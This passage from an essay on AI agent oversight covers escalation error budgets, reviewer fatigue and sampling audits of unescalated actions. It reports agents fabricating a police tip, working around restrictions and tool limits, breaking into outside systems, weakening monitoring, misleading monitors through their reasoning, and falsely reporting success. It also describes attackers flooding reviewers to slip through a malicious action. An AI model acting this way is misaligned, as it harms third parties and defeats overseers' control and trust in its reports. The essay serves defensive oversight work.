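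The practice of limiting the two errors separately, with the stricter limit on misses, does transfer from trauma care. A company could cap the share of dangerous actions its agents fail to escalate, with a different cap for each class of severity, and also cap the number of escalations per reviewer. Neither limit gets easier to meet when agents propose more harmless actions. The company then doesn't need a separate target for the share of needless escalations, since these do harm mainly by taking up reviewers' time and delaying the agents.

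Such a cap has a precedent in industry. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable for chemical plant operators, and about 300 a day is the most they can manage.

### What happens when reviewers get tired

The cost threshold assumes that the cost and effectiveness of a review don't depend on how many reviews came before it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. For the study, Turan hand-labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions a reviewer should block. Many are deliberately hard, such as disguised commands to delete files or harmless commands that look alarming.

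A guard gives each action a risk score and sends actions at or above a cutoff to the reviewer. The penalty is 1 for a needless escalation, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that a reviewer should have blocked. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty, because the guard could avoid misses only by flagging nearly all the safe actions too.

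Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until only 20 percent is left:

reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity C of 25, reliability is down to 50 percent after 50 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

| Reviewer capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
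|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions, whatever the reviewer's capacity. The extra reviews tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrived.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions when the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100.

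Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. The best escalation rates of 64 to 72 percent should not be applied to real systems, because two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous and the simulated reviewer never gets a break. The labels are also open to dispute, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were safe.

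Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's commands during programming work. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Testers blocked it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. Overall, they blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's guard blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

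The decline supports Turan's assumption that reliability falls with load, but the low starting point contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user, and Anthropic sells the product that the comparison favors. Still, the gap is so large that these factors probably do not explain all of it. This is a serious problem for the analogy with trauma care, because a trauma team can do more for a severely injured patient than the staff who call it, whereas a reviewer who approves by habit may be worse than the guard at spotting danger.

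Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when they get more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions, the relevant history and a summary of the consequences approved 24 percent. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86 percent compared with 92 percent.

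A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the remaining difference could be chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be alert. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its prompts, and people used to approving almost every prompt would probably catch fewer unsafe requests.

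Decisions also took longer with the better prompt, at a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, 146 escalations take about 80 minutes to review and 590 take nearly five and a half hours.

The share of dangerous actions the system stops is the share the guard escalates multiplied by the share of those the reviewer judges correctly. If the guard escalates 95 of 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer judges 95 percent of those correctly, the system stops about 90. If a more cautious guard escalates 99 but the extra load reduces the reviewer's accuracy to 80 percent, the system stops only about 79. The more cautious guard stops more dangerous actions only if the reviewer's accuracy stays above about 91 percent. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the system would stop only about 14 even if the guard escalated all 100.

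### Why a quiet agent is not always a good one

A company that caps its reviewers' workload might start judging its agents by how rarely they ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) concludes that this is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention.

In their model, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent searches or works. The person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimize the total.

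Suppose that each period of delay, each interruption and each answer from the person carries a penalty of 1, and each search a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half the time. The records have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and one search would show whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer in half of cases.

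If the agent still has one period of other work, it should ask immediately. If the person is available, the agent does that work while it waits for the answer. Otherwise, it searches for the answer itself and withdraws the question if it finds it. The person now has to answer 75 percent of the time, but this policy still has the lowest total loss for that agent.

Which question a person should answer first also depends on the other questions waiting. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each question delays the other tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three simple rules for when to ask. They also tested it with real language-model agents that handled purchases. Its advantage over a policy that ignored these delays was clear only when the person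 was rarely available and searching was expensive. In that case it reduced cost by 11 percent on average, but the reduction varied widely between runs.

The model leaves out most of what makes escalation dangerous. In it, answers and successful searches are always correct, agents never act on a guess, and the person never gets tired. The agents also ask for information rather than for permission to do something risky. So the study doesn't show how many escalations are safe, but it supports using a workload cap only as a limit, without rewarding agents for staying far below it. Since questions and approvals may go to the same person, both should count toward the cap.

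### A sample error budget

An asymmetric error budget limits each type of error a system may make and allows more of the less harmful type. The numbers in this example are invented, and a company would have to choose its own by estimating how much harm each type of error does. As before, agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 need a person. Three reviewers each handle at most 50 escalations in an eight-hour shift, or about one every ten minutes, so together they can handle at most 150.

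The severity classes use a 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic applied to real sessions. A 0 is a fully reversible local change, a 7 is harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company.

| Class | Example | Actions needing a person | Miss ceiling | Escalation cap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (7–10) | Deleting production data | 10 | 1% | 50 | The agent stops, and an experienced reviewer sees the action and the steps that led to it |
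| Serious (4–6) | Emailing a customer | 90 | 20% | 100 | The agent sets the action aside and continues with other work until any reviewer answers |
| Minor (0–3) | Overwriting a scratch file | None | None | 0 | The guard allows or blocks the action without a person |

A guard that just meets the ceilings catches about ten critical actions and 72 serious ones. It can also make 40 needless escalations in the critical class (80 percent of that class's escalations) and 28 in the serious class (28 percent). A single overtriage target of 35 percent would not allow that many false alarms in the critical class, where they are most worthwhile.

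Staying within the whole budget requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.7 percent. Claude Code's guard has a rate of 0.4 percent and misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, so it would stay within the cap and the ceiling for serious actions. If it misses critical actions just as often, it would far exceed their 1 percent ceiling. Even the quick filter alone, which misses 6.6 percent, would exceed that ceiling. A company could add fixed rules for critical actions, such as escalating every command that changes a production database, regardless of the guard's output.

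Blocking a minor action can cause little disruption because the agent can try something else. When Anthropic's guard blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a similar system. Its guard blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, but only about 7 percent of conversations are interrupted at all. Because this kind of block disrupts less, it is justified at a lower level of risk, as is calling a smaller trauma team.

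On some days, the guard will have to escalate more than 150 actions to stay within the miss ceilings. It's then usually better for the company to slow the agents down than to raise the guard's cutoff, which means more missed escalations, or exceed the cap, which means more mistakes by tired reviewers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Most of an agent's actions can wait, so the company has an option that a trauma system doesn't have with its patients.

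A theoretical result offers some support for putting safety before workload. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that chooses whether to ask and a person who chooses whether to check. They prove that, if the two share the same goals, one of the policies that avoid all safety violations requires the least oversight. But even the least oversight may be more than three reviewers can provide, so the budget also needs a rule for overload:

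1. Reviewers see critical actions first, and serious actions wait.
2. If the queue exceeds one day's capacity, the company pauses its lowest-priority agents or calls in more reviewers.
3. If managers decide that serious actions can't wait, they may raise the miss ceiling for that class for a limited time, and they record the decision.
4. The ceiling for critical actions never changes, and a critical action that nobody has reviewed does not go ahead.

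Letting escalated actions wait for review is enough only during short peaks. If the guard escalates 200 actions every day and the reviewers can handle 150, the queue grows by 50 a day and reaches 250 after five days. To stop this growth, the company has to pause about a quarter of the agents' work or add a fourth reviewer.

Some companies loosen the thresholds instead. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. That is sensible for questions about reservations, but for critical actions it would allow more misses when fewer people are available to notice them. It would also help an attacker who floods the reviewers with routine requests. Under the sample rule, such an attacker could halt the agents, which would be disruptive but much better than getting a malicious action approved.

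The rule works badly when delaying an action causes harm, as with shutting out an intruder or canceling a mistaken payment before it clears. The company should decide in advance which of these actions an agent may take without asking, because a reviewer may get to them too late.

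## Auditing the escalations an AI agent did not make

A company learns about needless escalations when a reviewer opens a request, sees that the action is harmless and approves it, which leaves an entry in a log. Missed escalations are among the actions that the agent carried out without asking, and normally nobody reads those. Trauma systems have a milder version of this problem. A severely injured patient whom the trauma team never saw still has a hospital diagnosis that reviewers can search for, while an agent's unescalated action has no record of whether it needed escalation until someone reviews it.

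In the previous section's example, agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 need a person. A guard that catches 95 of the 100 and makes 51 needless escalations leaves 9,854 actions unescalated. Five of these are misses, and the company has to estimate the number of misses without reading all 9,854 actions.

### An agent that never escalates

The matrix method would divide the misses by all unescalated actions. The table shows the result for three guards. The last two each make 51 needless escalations a day.

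| Guard | Missed | Unescalated | Matrix undertriage | Share of the 100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| Catches half | 50 | 9,899 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Catches 95 percent | 5 | 9,854 | 0.05% | 5% |

All three guards, including the one that does nothing, meet a 5 percent limit on the matrix rate. Lowering the limit to 0.05 percent wouldn't solve the problem, because on a day when only ten actions need a person, a guard that misses five of them has about the same 0.05 percent rate as the best guard in the table.

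The company should instead cap the share of actions needing a person that the guard misses, and state the denominators for both missed and needless escalations. Here the guard missed 5 of the 100 actions that needed a person, and 51 of its 146 escalations were needless. Adelante's *haiku-4.5 for customer support agents*, a commercial scorecard, also uses a separate denominator for each error. The model escalated 13 percent of the tickets it could have solved and 79 percent of those that only a person could handle, so it missed 21 percent of the latter. That calculation is easy in a test, where whoever writes the tickets knows which ones need a person.

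In real use, even the count of 95 caught actions is uncertain because it comes from the reviewers' verdicts. The paid testers in the previous section blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Reviewers like them would approve 82 of the 95, and the log would list 133 of the 146 escalations as needless. Managers might conclude that the guard is too cautious. An audit therefore has to include some approved escalations as well as the unescalated actions.

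### A false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of agents that carried on where they should have stopped. Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

- Running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- Working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
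- Using link-shortening services to get around limits in the agent's own web tool

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up message from a possible witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), this happened on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, but Anthropic's own account gives October 8.

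Detection therefore took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the first of those dates. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If Anthropic had waited for a complaint, it might never have found out about the tip.

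Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and that the model seemed to be producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone. Both statements may be true, but the small impact was partly luck, because a more convincing tip could have taken up investigators' time.

### Deciding what counts as a miss

Auditors should write down their reference standard before they read any actions. Otherwise they will tend to excuse actions that happened to turn out well or that the agent justified persuasively. The table applies four possible standards to the police tip.

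| Standard | Main weakness | Is the police tip a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| The action did harm | Depends on luck, and harm may appear late or never come to light | Probably not, since nobody acted on it |
| Nobody could undo the action | Includes many harmless actions, such as routine emails | Yes, because the agent could not take the message back |
| The action broke a stated permission | Doesn't cover situations that the rules leave out | Disputed |
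| A second reviewer would have stopped or changed the action | Depends on the reviewer's care and information | Almost certainly |

The answer under the permission standard is disputed because of how Anthropic worded its instructions. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) implies that the model broke the rule. That is reasonable if a false lead in a murder case counts as destructive, but Anthropic may have been thinking of deleted data.

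The second reviewer's verdict is the best main standard because it matches the definition of an action that needs a person. The other three can help that reviewer decide how serious a miss was. Auditors also need to decide whose permission counts. For example, an agent that obtains paid data without paying may not have disobeyed its user, but it has ignored a restriction set by the data's owner.

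*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a written standard for judging real work. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI oversight lab, had a language model judge about 8,600 sessions with coding agents against a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The model recorded whether the behavior was present, whether the verdict was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into production.

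An audit needs a second reviewer because the agent's own account can be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that one model submitted work in every trial of an experiment but had solved the task in only 44 percent of them, according to an independent check.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose auditors read 500 of the day's 9,854 unescalated actions, chosen at random. On average, they will find 500 × 5 / 9,854, or about 0.25, of the day's 5 misses. On 77 percent of days they will find none and estimate the share missed as zero. If they find one, their estimate will be 17 percent, because each sampled action represents about 20 actions, and 20 misses added to the 95 dangerous actions caught makes 115. A single day's sample therefore cannot produce an estimate near the true 5 percent.

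The auditors therefore have to combine many days. If the miss rate among unescalated actions is r, the probability of reading n of them without finding a miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a convenient approximation:

n ≈ 3 / r

With a target of 5 misses in 9,854 actions, n is about 5,900. If the auditors read that many actions and find no misses, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the guard meets the target. Over a 90-day quarter, this is 66 actions a day. At five minutes each, this would take one person five and a half hours a day, on top of the escalations that reviewers already handle.

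This test is hard to pass. A guard that exactly meets the target would produce about three misses in 5,900 reviews and would pass only 5 percent of the time. Even a guard that misses one action a day, instead of the five the target allows, would pass only about 55 percent of the time. If the auditors find one miss, they need about 9,300 reviews in total, with no further misses, to reach the same confidence.

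The formula also assumes that misses occur independently, but one agent could make all five of a day's misses in a single session, so auditors should spread the sample over many sessions. They also need to see the steps before each action, because a command that looks harmless on its own can complete a dangerous sequence.

### Reading the riskier actions more often

Auditors find more misses for the same effort if they oversample the actions most likely to be dangerous. Suppose that four of the five misses lie in the riskiest 5 percent of unescalated actions, or 493 actions a day. A random sample of 100 of these would include 0.8 misses on average, more than three times as many as a random sample of 500 from all unescalated actions. The audit in the table also includes a smaller sample of the remaining actions.

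| | Riskiest 5 percent | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unescalated actions a day | 493 | 9,361 |
| Misses a day, unknown to the auditors | 4 | 1 |
| Actions read a day | 100 | 50 |
| Actions that each review represents | 4.9 | 187 |
| Misses the auditors can expect to find in 90 days | 73 | 0.5 |

To estimate the daily total, the auditors multiply each miss by the number of actions it represents and divide the sum by 90. The 73 misses in the risky group come to about four a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly three to five. Without this weighting, the audit would greatly overstate how dangerous the agents are, because two thirds of the sample comes from the riskiest 5 percent of actions.

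The auditors would learn far less from the sample about the low-risk actions. They would probably find no misses in the 4,500 they read in a quarter, but there could still be about six misses among each day's 9,361 low-risk actions. With four misses a day in the risky group, the guard's overall miss rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 10 percent. To show that the low-risk actions contain at most one miss a day, the auditors would have to read about 28,000 of them without finding any.

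If auditors read only the risky group, they learn nothing about the rest. This is most dangerous when they select the group by the guard's own risk score, because actions the guard wrongly scores as low-risk will be left out of the audit. They should select the group partly by facts about each action, such as whether it sends something outside the company, spends money, deletes data or uses a password.

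*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues for dividing the sample into groups (strata) when testing automated graders. If 2 percent of an agent's work is defective, a natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, and missing one changes the grader's detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 defects, missing one changes the rate by only 2.5 points, though the overall results then need reweighting.

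Auditors should report the rate for each stratum as well as the total. Zhang found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9 percent of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset. The rate was 0.0 percent in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions. Pooling the two would give about 1.1 percent, which describes neither group of users. Zhang also warns against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

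### Letting a model read first

A language model can check far more actions than people can, but it also makes errors. If people review only the actions it flags, they will never count the misses it does not flag, a problem statisticians call verification bias. The same problem arises when people review only the actions that the guard escalates.

An audit by Anthropic had this limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used a Claude model to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

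Reading every unexplained case was sensible. But if staff read only transcripts the model had flagged, they can't tell from those how many harmful conversations it missed. Also, if staff find no problem in thirty transcripts, up to about one in ten of the group they came from could still have one.

The remedy is to have people also check a random sample of what the model did not flag, and weight those results to account for the sampling rate. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this at the lowest cost. Its method tests whether the true rate is an acceptable p₀ or an unacceptable p₁. It builds on the sequential probability ratio test, in which an evaluator updates the evidence after every review and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

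For example, p₀ could be 1 miss in 10,000 actions and p₁ could be 5 in 10,000. Each miss a person finds multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of p₁ by 5, and each clean review multiplies it by about 0.9996. With a 5 percent risk of each wrong conclusion, the evaluator stops when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. Two misses within the first 690 or so reviews are enough to fail the guard, but passing it takes about 7,400 clean reviews, which take months.

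Ham and colleagues let the evaluator choose at each step whether to rely on the AI score, send the item straight to a person, or get the score first and then decide whether a person should check it. In their simulations, this cost up to 39 percent less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when the AI scores were informative but human checks were still worth paying for.

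An audit of rare misses may save less. When the AI's error rates are unknown, the method starts with a pilot sample that both the AI and a person evaluate. With 5 misses in 9,854 actions, a random pilot of 2,000 would contain about one miss, far too few to estimate how often the AI overlooks them, so the pilot would have to include additional dangerous actions from past incidents or tests.

### What an audit could have caught

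Routine random sampling would almost certainly have missed the Philadelphia tip. At 66 reviews a day out of 9,854 actions, each action has a 0.7 percent chance of being sampled. In the stratified audit, the chance would be 20 percent if the tip fell in the risky group and about 0.5 percent if it did not. If auditors had read every form an agent submitted to an outside website, they could have found the tip the next day.

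That rule would have been fairly easy to think of beforehand, even though it is being suggested in hindsight, because messages to strangers are an obvious thing to watch. Sampling also works better when a behavior recurs. If agents had submitted 20 such forms, a 20 percent sample would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one. But even a perfect audit would have found the tip only after the agent had sent it, so actions that can't wait for an audit need a person's approval first.

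More serious incidents can be rarer still. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found six such runs among 141,006 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A random sample of 5,900 runs would have had about a 22 percent chance of including at least one of the six. A company has to search all of its records to find events this rare.

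Even a full search covers only the records that someone thought to include. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Anthropic found the police tip 19 days after publishing this assessment, so a search that finds nothing else as severe can still leave smaller misses undiscovered.

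An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the reviewing model. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads this reasoning and found that it would have missed the most worrying of the incidents. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. One precaution is to have another model judge the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. That model would lose some useful evidence, but the agent's reasoning couldn't mislead it.

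### Broken rules and missing rules

After auditors confirm a miss, they should record whether the agent or guard broke a written rule or whether no rule covered the case. Trauma reviewers make the same distinction, and in Fresno it showed that better compliance with the rules would barely have helped.

The police tip seems to have resulted mainly from an inadequate rule, because the instructions allowed form submissions in general. Anthropic could fix that by adding one line. But Fortune reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission". If the model had been told to stop there, it broke a rule much like the one missing in the Philadelphia case. Adding a line to the instructions would then not be enough, and the company would need a control that the agent can't ignore.

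Anthropic appears to have reached a similar conclusion. It says most of the cases are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is changing Claude's training to make this less likely, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its new blocking tools stopped all of the described cases in tests, which is a useful minimum but weak evidence about new cases, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch.

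### The review cycle

A company could run the audit on the suggested schedule below, though one with fewer agents might need longer intervals.

| When | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Read the day's sample and report any critical miss to a manager the same day |
| Every week | Settle disagreements and record whether each miss came from a broken or an inadequate rule |
| Every quarter | Estimate the share missed in each severity class, with the counts, and compare it with the ceiling |
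| After any change to the model, the guard or the rules | Start a new count, without adding the old clean reviews to it |

A company should continue the quarterly estimate even when the results are good. Ontario's new criteria reduced undertriage, but it later rose again, and a company that audits only after a change would miss a similar rise.

Two people should judge each possible miss and a random share of the clean reviews. Neither should have approved the original action, be responsible for keeping escalations low, or see the guard's risk score before deciding. For serious incidents, an outside investigator is better. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins.

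The judges should record their verdicts separately before discussing them, and mark close decisions as Zhang's rubric does. If they later agree, the original disagreement should stay in the record. Frequent disagreement about one kind of action usually means the reference standard is unclear.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when misses are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of two graders who both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree 90 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

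kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If two auditors pass every action in the sample, they agree 100 percent of the time, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Two bored auditors could produce that result. The company can check whether the auditors are paying attention by adding some known dangerous actions to the sample and counting how many they catch.

The company should decide in advance which audit results will change the guard's threshold. Since misses are the worse error, tightening can require less evidence than loosening. The company might tighten the threshold when the estimated share missed exceeds the ceiling, and loosen it only when the upper end of the confidence interval is below the ceiling. In the stratified example, the share missed could be between 4 and 10 percent, so loosening would be unjustified.

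A single critical miss should lead to an immediate investigation and perhaps a new rule for that kind of action. It is a poor reason to change the threshold for other kinds, as one hospital found when it redesigned its triage after a single bad case. The company should also loosen thresholds for one class of action at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority step by step within a class, without counting good results in one class, such as file edits, as evidence for another, such as sending payments.

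### Agents that expect a check

An AI agent may act differently if it expects someone to check its work, whereas a patient's injury is the same whether or not anyone audits the triage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of behavioral audit transcripts from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

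Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved the results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong.

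Staged tests with planted dangerous actions are an easy way to find weaknesses in an agent, but they don't reliably measure how often it misses escalations in real use. To estimate that rate, auditors should sample real work after the agent has finished it, so that the agent can't detect which actions they will review.
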